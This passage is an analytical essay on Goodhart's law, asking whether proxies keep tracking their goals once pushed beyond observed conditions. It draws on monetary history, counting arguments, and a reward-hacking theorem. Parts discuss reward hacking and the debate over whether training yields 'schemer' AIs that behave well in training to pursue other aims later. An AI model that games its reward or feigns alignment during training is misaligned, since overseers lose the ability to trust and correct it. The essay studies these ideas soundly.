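# Whether proxies for hard-to-measure goals usually stay correlated with them

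## What the question asks and the terms it needs

People usually quote Goodhart's law as a warning that a measure stops being useful once somebody makes it a target. The law is named after Charles Goodhart, an economist who spent many years advising the Bank of England. It comes up wherever people want something they cannot measure and instead pursue a proxy, which is something measurable that has so far been correlated with their goal. The question is how often a proxy keeps tracking the goal once people push it beyond the circumstances in which the two have been observed together. One answer is "almost never". The opposing answer is that people do not choose proxies at random, and that a sensibly chosen one is much more likely to keep tracking the goal.

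Gross domestic product (GDP) is a convenient example of a proxy. Scientific American's *GDP Is the Wrong Tool for Measuring What Matters* defines it as the monetary value of all the goods and services an economy produces in a given period, usually a year. Most countries have used it as their core metric of prosperity since the Second World War. Few people want GDP for its own sake. They want something like human flourishing, which has no direct measure, and economists haven't agreed on what such a measure should include. Bennett School's *Beyond GDP* (2026) quotes a letter in which a group of economists told the UN Secretary-General that "not all well-being indicators can be core measures of progress" and that somebody has to decide which ones are.

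In this example, flourishing is the goal, V, and GDP is the proxy, U. The error is W = V − U. The subtraction only makes sense if both are on the same scale, so we assume a statistician has scaled GDP to match flourishing as closely as possible across the economies observed so far. Those economies make up the observed domain, the range of circumstances in which people have seen the goal and proxy move together. In this domain, the two are positively correlated, meaning that higher GDP has generally gone with better lives.

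"On the whole" leaves room for exceptions. Goodhart himself described one with David Goodhart in *GDP has lost its usefulness as a measure of real growth* (2024): a middle-aged person gives up full-time work to look after an elderly relative at home. GDP loses part of the carer's contribution and the demand for a place in a private care home, yet in most cases the elderly person is much happier. *Beyond GDP*, from the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation, mentions an error in the other direction. The trade in illicit drugs adds to GDP, but the regulator does not consider it worthwhile.

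A correlation is only a tendency, so it can survive many cases in which the proxy and the goal diverge. A robust proxy stays positively correlated with the goal outside the observed domain, for example in an economy with fifty times the GDP of any on record. An accidental proxy is correlated with the goal in the observed domain but has no tendency to match it elsewhere. Correlation within the observed domain is not enough to determine which kind a proxy is.

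### Goodhart's sentence and Strathern's

In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began to steer the money supply as a more manageable intermediate variable. Each country tended to choose the monetary aggregate (a particular way of counting money) that had so far shown the most stable relationship with nominal incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Some weakening was to be expected after an oil shock and a property bust. But Goodhart recalled, in an encyclopedia entry reposted online as *Goodhart's law* (2018), that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the aggregates that countries had chosen as targets.

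At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He meant it as a humorous, throwaway line. He said it was based on no deep analysis, "just some limited empirical observation".

The best-known wording came later, in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern about the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Writers now use the two wordings interchangeably. The philosophy paper *against proxy*, for instance, gives Strathern's words but cites Goodhart's 1975 work for them.

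The swap turns Goodhart's claim about a relationship between two quantities into Strathern's claim about what happens to a single quantity. Dan Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, shows with two examples why this matters. A thermostat measures and targets the temperature of a room, and temperature remains a good measure of what the thermostat is there to control. Health officials trying to eliminate smallpox can target the number of infections, and that number remains a good measure of their success. In both cases the target is the thing people care about. Davies takes Goodhart's point to be about policy that relies on proxies for the hidden internal state of a complex system, and he treats gaming as a wider problem that can also occur when the target isn't a proxy.

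Goodhart's claim does not require the original regularity to be a fluke, either. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart’s Law?*, imagines a statistician who finds that births rise and fall with the number of wedding rings sold a year or so earlier. The correlation is real, since people buy rings, marry and have children. But it depends on customs, and if a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples would marry without rings and have children anyway. Steele also quotes a milder sentence of Goodhart's about what happens to past statistical relationships when policy changes: "there would be no guarantee of their exact continuation in the future". This is a much weaker claim than that they will fail. Neither Goodhart's famous sentence nor Strathern's includes an estimate of how often they fail.

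### Four outcomes, and four ways to reach them

Part of the confusion comes from using one name for several different results of optimizing a proxy hard. The forum page *Constructing Goodhart* gives a simple example. Someone chooses two numbers, x and y, subject to x² + y² = 2, and wants their sum, V = x + y, to be as large as possible. Because y is hard to measure, they maximize the proxy U = x instead. The best choice is x = y = 1, where V = 2. Maximizing x gives x = √2 and y = 0, where V is about 1.41.

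The missing 0.59 is a shortfall, the amount of the goal lost by maximising the proxy instead. In the LessWrong post *The reverse Goodhart problem*, Stuart Armstrong calls this part of the problem a tautology, since the best way to maximise a goal V is to maximise V. Maximising a proxy can at best yield as much of the goal as maximising the goal itself.

Maximising a proxy can leave the goal higher or lower than it was at the start, depending on where the person starts. Suppose they start at x = −1 and y = 1, where V = 0. As x rises to 1, the goal climbs to 2. As x rises further, V falls, so the correlation is lost and, in this case, reversed. (In other cases the goal may stop responding to the proxy.) V still ends at 1.41, well above where it started. Had the person started at x = y = 1, pushing x to the same end point would have lowered V from 2 to 1.41. This is a decline, in which maximising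 the proxy leaves the goal lower than it was at the start.

The last possibility is that the goal rises faster than the proxy, which gets less attention because nobody complains about it. A commenter under Armstrong's post gave the example of a goal V = X² + Y and a proxy U = X. If Y stays fixed, moving X from 2 to 3 adds 1 to the proxy and 5 to the goal, and moving it from 10 to 11 adds 21 to the goal. The commenter also questioned comparing the rates at all, because maximising V and maximising its logarithm lead to the same actions, at least when outcomes are certain. A difference in rates may therefore reflect only the choice of scale.

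These are outcomes. A separate classification, which Scott Garrabrant introduced and which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, develop, sorts the mechanisms. They define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimisation, of the statistical relationship between the goal and the proxy, and they distinguish four kinds:

- In the regressional kind, selecting for a high proxy also selects for whatever noise pushes the proxy above the goal.
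- In the extremal kind, selection moves the world into a region where the old relationship no longer holds.
- In the causal kind, the person in charge intervenes and thereby breaks the path that linked proxy to goal, as a teacher does who raises grades by altering them.
- In the adversarial kind, other people with goals of their own cause the collapse, like the (possibly legendary) residents of colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

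Goodhart's explanation of his monetary case is closest to the adversarial kind. He says that people with an incentive to meet a target adjust their behaviour, and that the authorities, who want to claim success, may adjust theirs or overlook the manipulation. The claim that almost every proxy fails outside the observed domain is mostly about the extremal kind, and would apply even if nobody gamed the proxy.

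### Priors, updates and regression to the mean

Much of the later argument uses terms from Bayesian probability. A prior is the probability someone gives a hypothesis before considering a piece of evidence. The likelihood is how probable that evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. The posterior is the probability of the hypothesis after considering the evidence. Multiplying each rival hypothesis's prior by its likelihood, then rescaling the results so they add up to one, gives the posteriors.

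Suppose that, of 100 candidate proxies, 10 are robust and 90 have no lasting tie to the goal. Suppose also that a robust proxy shows a correlation in the available data nine times in ten, and that one of the others does so three times in ten, by luck or through some temporary arrangement. Then 9 robust proxies and 27 of the others will show a correlation. An analyst who draws one candidate at random and sees a correlation should raise the probability that it is robust from 10 per cent to 9/36, or 25 per cent, which means it is still probably not robust.

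Both inputs are open to dispute. The 10 per cent is a prior over proxies, and "at random" is a selection rule, which describes how someone chose the proxy. An analyst who chose a proxy because of its known causal link to the goal would have no reason to start from 10 per cent.

Regression to the mean is the tendency of extreme measurements to overstate whatever they measure. Manheim and Garrabrant model the proxy as the goal plus random noise. If the goal and the noise follow independent bell curves, both centred on zero and equally wide, an option that scores 2 on the proxy has an expected goal value of 1, because on average half of the score is noise. An option that scores 4 has an expected goal value of 2. Both scores overstate the expected goal value, but the option with the higher score is still expected to be better, so this is a much milder problem than a lost correlation.

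It may also explain a little of what Goodhart saw in 1975. If a central bank picks the aggregate with the steadiest record, some of that steadiness is probably luck, and the record should worsen afterwards even if no bank or borrower reacts to the target. This luck would make the chosen aggregates decline most from their earlier records, but it would not by itself make them worse than the aggregates nobody chose.

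### The exchange under Armstrong's post

Commenters on *The reverse Goodhart problem* disagree about whether proxies usually fail. Armstrong began by separating the guaranteed shortfall from a possible downturn, in which progress towards the goal slows and then reverses as someone maximises the proxy. He argued that this downturn is not a general feature of goals and proxies, because for any proxy U and goal V that show it, another goal, 2U − V, does the opposite under the same proxy. He also gave a more natural example, a utilitarian who cares about total or average welfare but pursues the proxy "do the best for the worst off". One commenter doubted this example, expecting average welfare to drop as the last of the effort went to the worst off. Armstrong concluded that people who expect the downturn must know something special about the goal and the proxy, and that this knowledge needs explaining.

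A commenter replied that building the goal out of the proxy was "cheating for all practical purposes", since the difficulty is that nobody can measure the goal well. The commenter read Goodhart's law as a claim about a random draw. A proxy chosen only because it correlated with the goal in the past (the commenter stressed "only") will almost certainly not correlate with it near the optimum. More formally, the commenter asserted that any potential proxy with an observed correlation to the goal V will, with probability 1, be uncorrelated with V outside the observed domain. On this view, Armstrong's well-behaved pairs may exist, but the probability of drawing one is 0.

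Armstrong answered with proxies that have a simple relation to the goal. In his example, the goal is the largest of a set of variables. He said this goal is positively correlated in practice with most proxies that are simple to express in terms of the same variables. The simplest such proxy is a single variable. If it increases far enough, it becomes the largest, and from then on the goal rises by the same amount. Armstrong said he had thought of Goodhart's law as an observation about human society, and he asked whether there was a reference for the mathematical version.

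The commenter offered no proof of this strongest form of the claim. They explained that the mathematical language expressed an intuition that "something like this had to be true mathematically", and that this now seemed "significantly less likely" because Armstrong didn't know of such a result.

The commenter kept the idea but recast it in Bayesian terms. In this version, Goodhart's law describes the prior probability that a good-looking proxy really is good, which the commenter puts at "virtually 0". It isn't a claim about any single pair of goal and proxy, since that would amount to denying that statistical regularities exist. Additional evidence, such as knowing that the proxy has a simple expression in terms of the goal, will "obviously" shift the probabilities.

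The change from 0 to "virtually 0" matters because, in an update like the one above, a prior of exactly zero stays at zero whatever the likelihoods are. A prior of one in a million rises to about one half on evidence that is a million times more likely if the proxy is robust than if it isn't. Once the commenter allows evidence to count, the commenter's law and Armstrong's example of the largest variable no longer refute each other. Armstrong and the commenter still have to settle how low the prior should be and how much people usually know about the proxies they choose. A simplicity prior, which gives more probability to relations with shorter descriptions, would start some proxies well above "virtually 0". Another commenter proposed asking whether there is a "good reason" to expect the correlation to last.

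Goodhart had watched a few years of monetary targets, in countries that had mostly picked them by the same rule. Someone else in the thread thought his law needed no such foundations because it was an empirical finding. That person credited Goodhart with a broader claim than he made, that proxies had diverged from goals in a bad way in many domains and never in a good way.

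## The argument that almost every proxy fails outside the observed domain

A commenter on Armstrong's post claimed that proxies fail "with probability 1", but backed away from the claim because they had no mathematical result to support it. Such a result exists and is easy to prove, but it requires a premise that nobody in the thread stated.

In this argument, someone chooses a proxy for a goal V from all the functions that assign a number to each possible outcome, and then maximises it. The only condition is that the proxy correlates with V in the observed domain. A huge number of functions meet this condition, because it constrains their values only on outcomes people have already seen. They can take any values on all other outcomes, and few of the ways to fill in those values follow V.

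Maximising a proxy also moves people away from the outcomes they tested it on. Suppose they have observed 50 outcomes, another 10,000 are possible, and the proxy's values are distributed the same way in both groups. The proxy's highest value then falls among the observed 50 only about one time in 200. Maximising therefore nearly always selects an outcome from the unobserved group, where nobody has checked the proxy's correlation with the goal and where it probably doesn't hold.

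The commenter who asked for a "good reason" to expect a correlation to last made the same point more cautiously, saying that a correlation in one region is not in itself a good reason to expect one far away.

### The missing premise

"Few" and "probably" depend on a probability measure over functions, which is a rule for how likely each function is to be drawn. If there are infinitely many functions, "almost every" means nothing without such a rule. Counting each function once, which is possible when there are finitely many, is also a choice of rule.

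For example, suppose every outcome is either good or bad, the proxy labels each one good or bad, and 20 outcomes are still unobserved. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways to label those 20, whatever labels the proxy gave in the observed domain. Only 21,700 of them, about 2 per cent, agree with the goal on 15 or more of the 20. If each function counts once, the proxy's record is irrelevant to how well it will match the goal on unobserved outcomes. A proxy that has matched the goal a million times in a row has the same 50 per cent chance of matching it next time as one that has never matched it.

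The argument therefore needs the further premise that the proxy's values on unobserved outcomes are independent of both V and the proxy's values on observed outcomes, and with that premise the conclusion follows by arithmetic.

Suppose there are 10,000 unobserved outcomes, and the proxy's value on each is drawn independently from the same distribution. The correlation between proxy and goal across those outcomes then has mean 0 and variance 1/9,999, so its standard deviation is about 0.01. With this many outcomes, the distribution of the correlation is very close to a bell curve. The probability that the correlation is above 0.05 or below -0.05, which is more than five standard deviations from the mean, is therefore about 6 in 10 million. This probability is the same whether the correlation in the observed domain was 0.3 or 0.99.

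Half of these random proxies will have a positive correlation with the goal, but it is typically about 0.01, too small to be useful. Chance correlations are larger in small regions. Among only the 100 outcomes that score highest on the proxy, the correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.1 and exceeds 0.05 in size roughly 62 per cent of the time, but it is negative as often as positive. "Uncorrelated near the optimum" is therefore best read as "with no tendency to correlate there", which is true of an accidental proxy.

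### The geometric version, and what "probability 1" means

The same result can be stated geometrically. The goal's values on the 10,000 outcomes, with their average subtracted from each, form an arrow in a space with 10,000 dimensions. The proxy's values, with their own average subtracted, form another. The correlation between goal and proxy is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

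If the proxy's values come from a bell curve, its arrow is equally likely to point in any direction. In a plane, only about 3 per cent of directions lie within 2.9 degrees of perpendicular to a given arrow. With 10,000 outcomes, all but about 6 in 10 million directions do. This is because a random arrow spreads its length over all the dimensions, and only one of them runs along the goal's arrow while thousands are perpendicular to it.

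For any finite number of outcomes, there are exceptions, such as a proxy that equals V everywhere. As the number of outcomes n grows, the standard deviation of the correlation shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the probability that the correlation exceeds any fixed positive value tends to 0. "With probability 1" describes that limit. It would be badly wrong if applied literally to 10,000 outcomes, because if the values vary continuously, the probability that the correlation is exactly zero is 0.

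Even in the limit, an event with probability 0 is still possible. A number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has probability 0 of being exactly one half, but it could be one half. The limit also assumes that each additional outcome is drawn independently. Under a prior that correlates neighbouring outcomes, 10,000 outcomes might be equivalent to only a handful of independent ones.

### A theorem about reward functions

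A theorem from machine learning appears to support this argument, and it doesn't need a probability measure. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) studied reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. A policy is the software's rule for choosing an action in each situation, and a stochastic policy can leave the choice partly to chance. The designer cares about a true reward, V, but trains the software on a proxy reward, U.

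Two rewards, U and V, are called hackable if they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. Otherwise they are unhackable, and raising the expected proxy can never lower the expected goal.

In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the goal gives one point for each clean room. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot doesn't choose which rooms to clean at random. Leaving out only the kitchen can make the proxy score two outcomes equally when the goal prefers one, but it can't reverse their order.

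This safety disappears if the robot can randomise. Suppose one policy cleans the attic 60 per cent of the time and does nothing else, so its expected score is 0.6 on both the proxy and the goal. Another policy cleans the attic half the time and the kitchen every time, so it scores 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the goal. The first policy scores higher on the proxy, although it is much worse on the goal.

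Skalse and colleagues prove that in every environment with finitely many states and actions, two rewards are unhackable over all stochastic policies only if one of them has the same value for every policy or both rank all policies identically. (Their abstract mentions only the first case.) Drawing the numbers in both reward functions independently from a continuous distribution would produce such a pair with probability zero, unless the environment offered only one two-way choice.

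The proof relies on expected reward being a weighted sum. The reward for each action in each state is multiplied by how often the policy takes that action there, with later steps counting for less. Each reward function therefore has a direction in the space of these frequencies in which expected reward rises fastest. Software that can randomise can shift the frequencies slightly in any direction within that space. Unless the direction of fastest increase is the same for U and V, some small shift raises expected reward under one and lowers it under the other.

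The impossibility result still holds when we consider only policies that score close to the best on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. It does not hold for a finite list of policies, where some informative proxy is always unhackable without being equivalent to the goal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this finite-list result by adding the condition that the policies' frequencies must not all lie on a single line. It also extends the impossibility result to software that plans with an imperfect model of its environment. With a large enough set of policies, the model will rank some pair the wrong way round unless it is trivial or ranks every policy correctly. The conditions that allow unhackable proxies for finite lists are not enough to prevent this problem in models.

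None of this shows that proxies usually lose their correlation with the goal, because a single misranked pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable. Suppose the directions in which the proxy and the goal increase fastest are about 8 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.99). The proxy is then an excellent guide to small random changes of policy, since it is wrong about whether they are improvements only 4.5 per cent of the time. If the directions are perpendicular, the proxy is wrong half the time and therefore useless as a guide, but both proxies count as hackable.

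Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is "arguably too strict". It counts policies with a low proxy score and a high true reward, which software maximising the proxy is unlikely to find. For example, they note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They also write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the standard "clearly too restrictive" and asks for a definition that separates reasonable proxies from rewards with no relation to the goal. The theorem shows that almost any proxy could mislead somebody somewhere, but not how often that happens, because it includes no observed domain in which to measure the frequency.

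### The same premise defeats all induction

The counting argument does address correlation, but it relies on far too strong a premise, that what happens on unobserved outcomes is independent of everything observed. If that were true, nobody could learn anything about unobserved outcomes from experience, with or without a proxy.

For example, suppose one forecaster predicts that the pattern so far will continue through the 20 unobserved outcomes, and another predicts that it will reverse. Averaged over all 1,048,576 ways to label those outcomes, each forecaster gets 10 right.

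The no-free-lunch theorems, associated with David Wolpert and William Macready, generalise the point to methods of learning and optimisation. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, quotes their conclusion that "any two algorithms are equivalent when their performance is averaged across all possible problems". Gyges accepts this but says it would matter only if real problems were drawn at random from all possible ones. The problems people want to solve tend to resemble each other, and methods that work on one often work on others.

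Gyges compares the mistake to a creationist argument that multiplies the odds against a working protein forming from scratch. A random draw would almost certainly not produce the protein behind green colour vision, but that protein is about 96 per cent similar to the one for red, so evolution can get from one to the other by modifying a protein that already works.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the problem harder to dismiss by inventing the property "grue". An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the second hypothesis implies that every emerald first examined after the date is blue. Each date gives a different version of grue, so there are endlessly many hypotheses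 on which emeralds stop turning up green and only one on which they never do, yet nobody infers that they are about to stop.

Armstrong's constructed goal, 2U − V, works much like grue. It is nearly equal to V wherever U and V agree, so no one can distinguish the two using observations from there. One commenter complained that "twice GDP minus human flourishing" is obviously more complicated than "human flourishing". Armstrong replied that if V′ = 2U − V, then V = 2U − V′, so each goal can be defined from the other.

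Goodman had made the same argument with colours. If "bleen" is the reverse of grue, then green things are those that are grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise. Which hypothesis looks complicated therefore depends on the vocabulary we start with. Goodman's own solution was to favour terms with a history of successful use in predictions. We can't learn which terms have that history by counting hypotheses.

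I think this objection succeeds against the unrestricted claim, because someone who accepts the premise for proxies needs a reason not to accept it for emeralds.

### The dispute over counting arguments

AI researchers have debated much the same argument for a different conclusion. Some worry that training could produce a "schemer", an AI that behaves well during training so it can pursue other aims later. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a long report on the possibility, suggested that a very wide range of goals would lead an AI to scheme, while only fairly specific goals would lead it to behave well without scheming. Other things equal, training would therefore be more likely to produce a schemer.

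Belrose and Pope (2024) answered this argument with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Of the functions that fit a neural network's training data, far more fail on everything else than generalise. By the same reasoning, neural networks should almost always fail on new data, but they don't.

The example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so about 10 to the power of 430 million functions get all 992 training problems right. The share of those functions that also get more than half of the test problems right was too small for standard high-precision software to compute. The trained networks generalised anyway. Here the correct sum is the goal, the 992 problems are the observed domain, and each function that gets them all right is a proxy that matches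 the goal throughout that domain.

Networks can represent the bad functions, but ordinary training avoids them. Belrose and Pope show that such functions are available by citing work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do almost perfectly on the training data and no better than chance on data held back for testing. Belrose and Pope trace the argument's mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possibility equal probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities it gives depend on how we divide up the possibilities, and it can even give any event a probability of one half, because "either it happens or it doesn't".

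Several people who replied under the essay agreed that counting functions gives the wrong answer, and said that defenders of the argument should count something else, such as settings of a network's parameters. A simple function corresponds to many more of these settings than a complicated one does. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, described counting and simplicity as two ways of looking at the same thing, because a short specification leaves spare bits that can take any value, so there are more ways to write it. Functions that generalise are well represented in this kind of count.

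Byrnes still thought the count was bad news about the goals of a powerful AI. If the AI can scheme, almost any goal would lead it to give the right answers in training, so those answers do little to narrow down its goal. This reply depends on the AI giving the right answers deliberately, which an economic statistic can't do.

Another participant asked what counting the possibilities contributes once they have unequal weights. Suppose a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips. Almost every guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6.

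The dispute resumed in May 2026 with a forum post, *counting arguments in ai safety*, which uses a puzzle known as Bertrand's paradox. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. It has no answer until someone specifies how to choose the chord. If we choose the chord's two endpoints at random, the probability is 1/3. If we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, it is 1/2. If we choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle, it is 1/4.

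A commenter replied that not knowing the sampling process doesn't help the optimist's case, because under almost any process, goals friendly to humans would make up a tiny fraction of the total unless somebody built very specific information into it. The post's author answered that of all the DNA sequences that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would produce something with legs, yet evolution readily produces legs. The author conceded that counting provides some evidence, but less the further the count is from the process that actually produces the outcome.

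A defender of the claim about proxies could give the commenter's reply, since functions that track V are rare under almost any measure that isn't built around V. But the example of legs is a good answer here too. Something rare among the possibilities can be common among the results of a particular process, and people who choose proxies usually know something about V.

### What the defender can still claim

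The defender could limit the claim to proxies that someone selected only for their past correlation and then pushed far from past conditions. That narrower claim wouldn't apply to emeralds, because the next emerald will come from much the same conditions as the last one.

Sometimes the narrow claim is exactly right. Suppose an analyst has 20 annual figures for V and searches a million series of random numbers for a match. About 300 of them will have a correlation with V above 0.7 by luck. If the analyst keeps one of those, its expected correlation with V in future years is zero, because the independence premise is true by construction.

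However, selecting a proxy only for its past correlation rarely gives every function that fits the data an equal chance. The designers of the addition network asked only for a good fit to 992 examples, but the training method's biases led to functions that generalised. The central banks of the 1970s chose their targets largely by track record, but they chose from a short list of measures of the money supply.

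The defender has a stronger case when conditions simply differ from those of the past. The addition networks were tested on more four-digit sums, which took them only slightly outside the observed domain. Belrose and Pope also cite a finding by John Miller and colleagues that performance in training is an excellent predictor of performance in testing, even when the test data look fairly different. But maximising a proxy means searching for the cases where the function gives its most extreme values, and test sets don't normally consist of those cases.

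A commenter on the essay describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023) in which a different kind of distance from the observed domain caused trouble. They trained software to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level. The software learned to go right, which was an accidental proxy for reaching the coin. Moving the coin to random positions in a couple of per cent of the training levels fixed the problem.

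So accidental proxies do get picked, but in this case a few observations from outside the old domain were enough to weed one out. If the counting argument's premise had been true of that software, it would have learned nothing from the extra levels about the next one. When a proxy is used far outside the conditions where it was observed, there is good reason to trust its record less. But to justify a figure as low as 6 in 10 million, the defender has to show that the record gives no information at all about the new conditions, and counting functions can't show that.

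## Whether losing the correlation also means losing value

If someone pushes a proxy far outside the observed domain and it loses its correlation with the goal, the proxy becomes useless as a guide. The goal itself could still end up higher than it started, lower, or about the same, though people usually assume it gets worse.

In *The reverse Goodhart problem*, Armstrong argues against a general decline using the paired goal V′ = 2U − V, which rises where V falls. Several commenters thought this was a trick, and a numerical example helps show how far they were right.

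### The nail factory

*All I know is Goodhart*, another of Armstrong's posts, describes a nail factory. The goal V is the number of true nails, and the proxy U is the number of straight pieces of metal. Armstrong expects a powerful agent that maximises U to take over a growing share of the world's metal production, so that U keeps rising while V falls sharply. He gives no figures, so the ones that follow are invented.

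| Stage | Straight pieces (U) | Nails (V) | Paired goal (2U − V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small run, observed | 100 | 98 | 102 |
| Large run, observed | 200 | 197 | 203 |
| First expansion | 1,000 | 700 | 1,300 |
| Second expansion | 10,000 | 400 | 19,600 |

In the two observed runs, V is 2 and 3 below the proxy, and V′ is 2 and 3 above it. The two errors always have the same size and opposite signs, because V′ − U = U − V. If a statistician has scaled the proxy by least squares, which leaves an error uncorrelated with the proxy, U has the same correlation with V′ as with V. A good record for the proxy is therefore no evidence about which kind of goal the factory's owner has.

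The two goals move in opposite directions during the expansion. Between 1,000 and 10,000 pieces, U rises by 9,000 and V falls by 300, so V′ rises by 18,300. Whenever V falls, V′ rises by more than twice the rise in U.

V′ is a strange goal. Nails are straight pieces of metal, so 2U − V awards one point for each nail and two for each straight piece that isn't a nail. Armstrong agrees that goals like this "don't really make sense as candidates for the true utility". But dismissing V′ for that reason requires knowing what people want from a nail factory, and that knowledge doesn't come from the general idea of a proxy.

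The goal V equals the proxy U plus an error W, so when the proxy rises, the goal falls only if the error falls by more. This happens in the second expansion, where the proxy rises by 9,000 and the error falls by 9,300, from −300 to −9,600. An error that varied randomly would not do this reliably. Under a prior that treats every error and its mirror image as equally likely, a decline in the goal is never more likely than not.

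### Replies to the paired goal

One commenter objected that Armstrong had fixed the proxy U first and then built a goal, V′, to suit it, which nobody can do in practice. The commenter gave the example of a rifle whose sights point one inch too far to the right. If x is the distance in inches to the right of the bullseye, the goal is V = −|x| and the proxy is U = 1 − |x − 1|. The two are identical for shots that land to the left of the bullseye. As the ammunition gets more accurate, the shots move right towards x = 1. Over the last inch, U rises from 0 to 1 and V falls from 0 to −1, while V′ rises from 0 to 3. But someone who had aimed for V′ from the start would almost certainly have missed it in some other way.

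The commenter is right that V′ isn't a typical goal and that its existence isn't evidence that well-behaved pairs are common. But Armstrong's claim was that decline needs an explanation, and the shooting example contains one. The score peaks at the bullseye, so even a near miss loses points. Far from the peak, the faulty sights help a lot. A shooter who starts ten inches to the left improves from −10 to −1 by trusting them, and only the final inch of that shift does harm.

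Another objection is that V′ takes longer to describe than V. Armstrong's answer, that each goal can be used to define the other, faced the same problem as Goodman's grue. A further reply in *The reverse Goodhart problem* was that the two are "almost equally hard to define", because V′ only adds U, which is easy to define by assumption. But under a simplicity prior, a small difference in description length can make a large difference in probability. If each additional bit halves a goal's probability and U takes 20 bits to describe, V′ could be about a million times less probable than V.

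That may be enough reason to ignore V′, but many simple goals also rise when someone tries to increase a proxy for them. A commenter gave the example of a game with a beginner strategy and an expert strategy, where the proxy is skill at the expert strategy. As a player gets better at it, the player loses less by neglecting the beginner strategy. Simplicity counts against Armstrong's construction, but it doesn't show that the remaining goals tend to fall.

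The earlier objection about scale also applies to proxies such as U = log V, which Armstrong offered as more natural cases in which the goal grows faster than the proxy. Maximising log V also maximises V, so no value is lost. The objection defeats any argument that depends on rates, including the "more than twice as fast" claim in the nail factory example.

An increasing transformation, such as a logarithm, can't turn a fall into a rise. When the number of nails drops from 700 to 400, its base-10 logarithm drops too, from 2.85 to 2.60. Gambles are an exception, because the scale can change which option has the higher average. A plan with equal chances of 1,000 nails and 10 nails averages 505, which is more than a certain 400. On the logarithmic scale the plan averages 2, which is less than 2.60. Whether the plan counts as a decline from a certain 400 nails depends on the scale on which the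 owner values nails.

V′ is contrived and may be complicated, and its exact speed is not meaningful, but Armstrong's main point still holds. A person who knows only that U has tracked V in the observed domain has no grounds for predicting that V will fall. One commenter had called Goodhart's law an empirical finding, and someone replied that the examples wouldn't all point the same way unless some mechanism made them.

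### Starting from a better-than-average position

Maximising an accidental proxy can do harm without any special mechanism. Under the counting argument's independence premise, it is like picking an unobserved outcome at random, so the expected value of the goal is its average across those outcomes. If things are already better than that average, maximising the proxy is expected to make them worse.

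For example, suppose an accidental proxy has zero correlation with the goal on unobserved outcomes, and the goal's values on those outcomes follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Someone who starts at 70 and maximises the proxy should expect to lose 20 points, and has about a 98 per cent chance of ending up lower. Someone who starts at 30 should expect to gain 20 points, and has the same chance of ending up higher. Someone who starts at 50 is equally likely to end up higher or lower.

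In this sense, indifference yields no correlation but doesn't cause harm. The commenter who tried to repair Goodhart's law by asking for a "good reason" for a correlation wrote that V "regresses back down to its mean" once the correlation breaks, but "down" assumes that V started above its mean.

For many human goals, it is reasonable to assume that losing the correlation also means losing value. A commenter on *All I know is Goodhart* argued that the trouble comes from optimising for something that "already has an unusually high value". Most ways of arranging a nail factory's metal and machinery would produce no nails. People have worked to reach one of the rare arrangements that do, so a random change would probably make things worse.

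However, the size of the expected loss depends on which outcomes are averaged. The average number of nails is close to zero across all physically possible arrangements of metal, but much higher across the arrangements a manager might seriously consider, and a badly run factory could fall below that higher average. The counting argument has the same difficulty with choosing a probability measure.

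*Constructing Goodhart* explains in more detail why the starting point matters. It uses the old story in which officials judged Soviet nail factories by the number of nails they made, and the factories turned out huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. In the post's version, the economic value of the output depends on the number, size and strength of the nails. The number of machines affects only the number of nails, so a manager can safely use the nail count to decide how many machines to run. The shape of the mould affects both the number and the size of the nails, so the nail count can be a misleading guide to choosing a mould.

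If the factory begins with a random mould, the nails are as likely to be too big as too small. Shrinking a mould that makes giant nails produces more nails and brings them closer to the right size, so pursuing the proxy is as likely to improve their size as to worsen it. But real factories don't begin with random moulds. Managers quickly adopt any change that improves one thing and harms nothing else, until none remain. Economists call that position Pareto-optimal.

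From there, making more nails means making them smaller or weaker, but the value of the output may still rise for a while. An overly perfectionist factory may be making too few nails and would benefit from a push for quantity. If the push continues, the factory passes the best compromise between quantity and quality, and the value of its output starts to fall. This mechanism is stronger than a return to the average, because each further increase in the proxy now reduces something else that matters.

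### When the proxy and the goal compete for resources

Another commenter on *All I know is Goodhart* gave an example in which the goal, in this report's notation, is V = x + 2y. So far y has always been 10 and x has varied between 1 and 4, so x has been perfectly correlated with the goal. Someone who doesn't know that y matters adopts U = x as the proxy.

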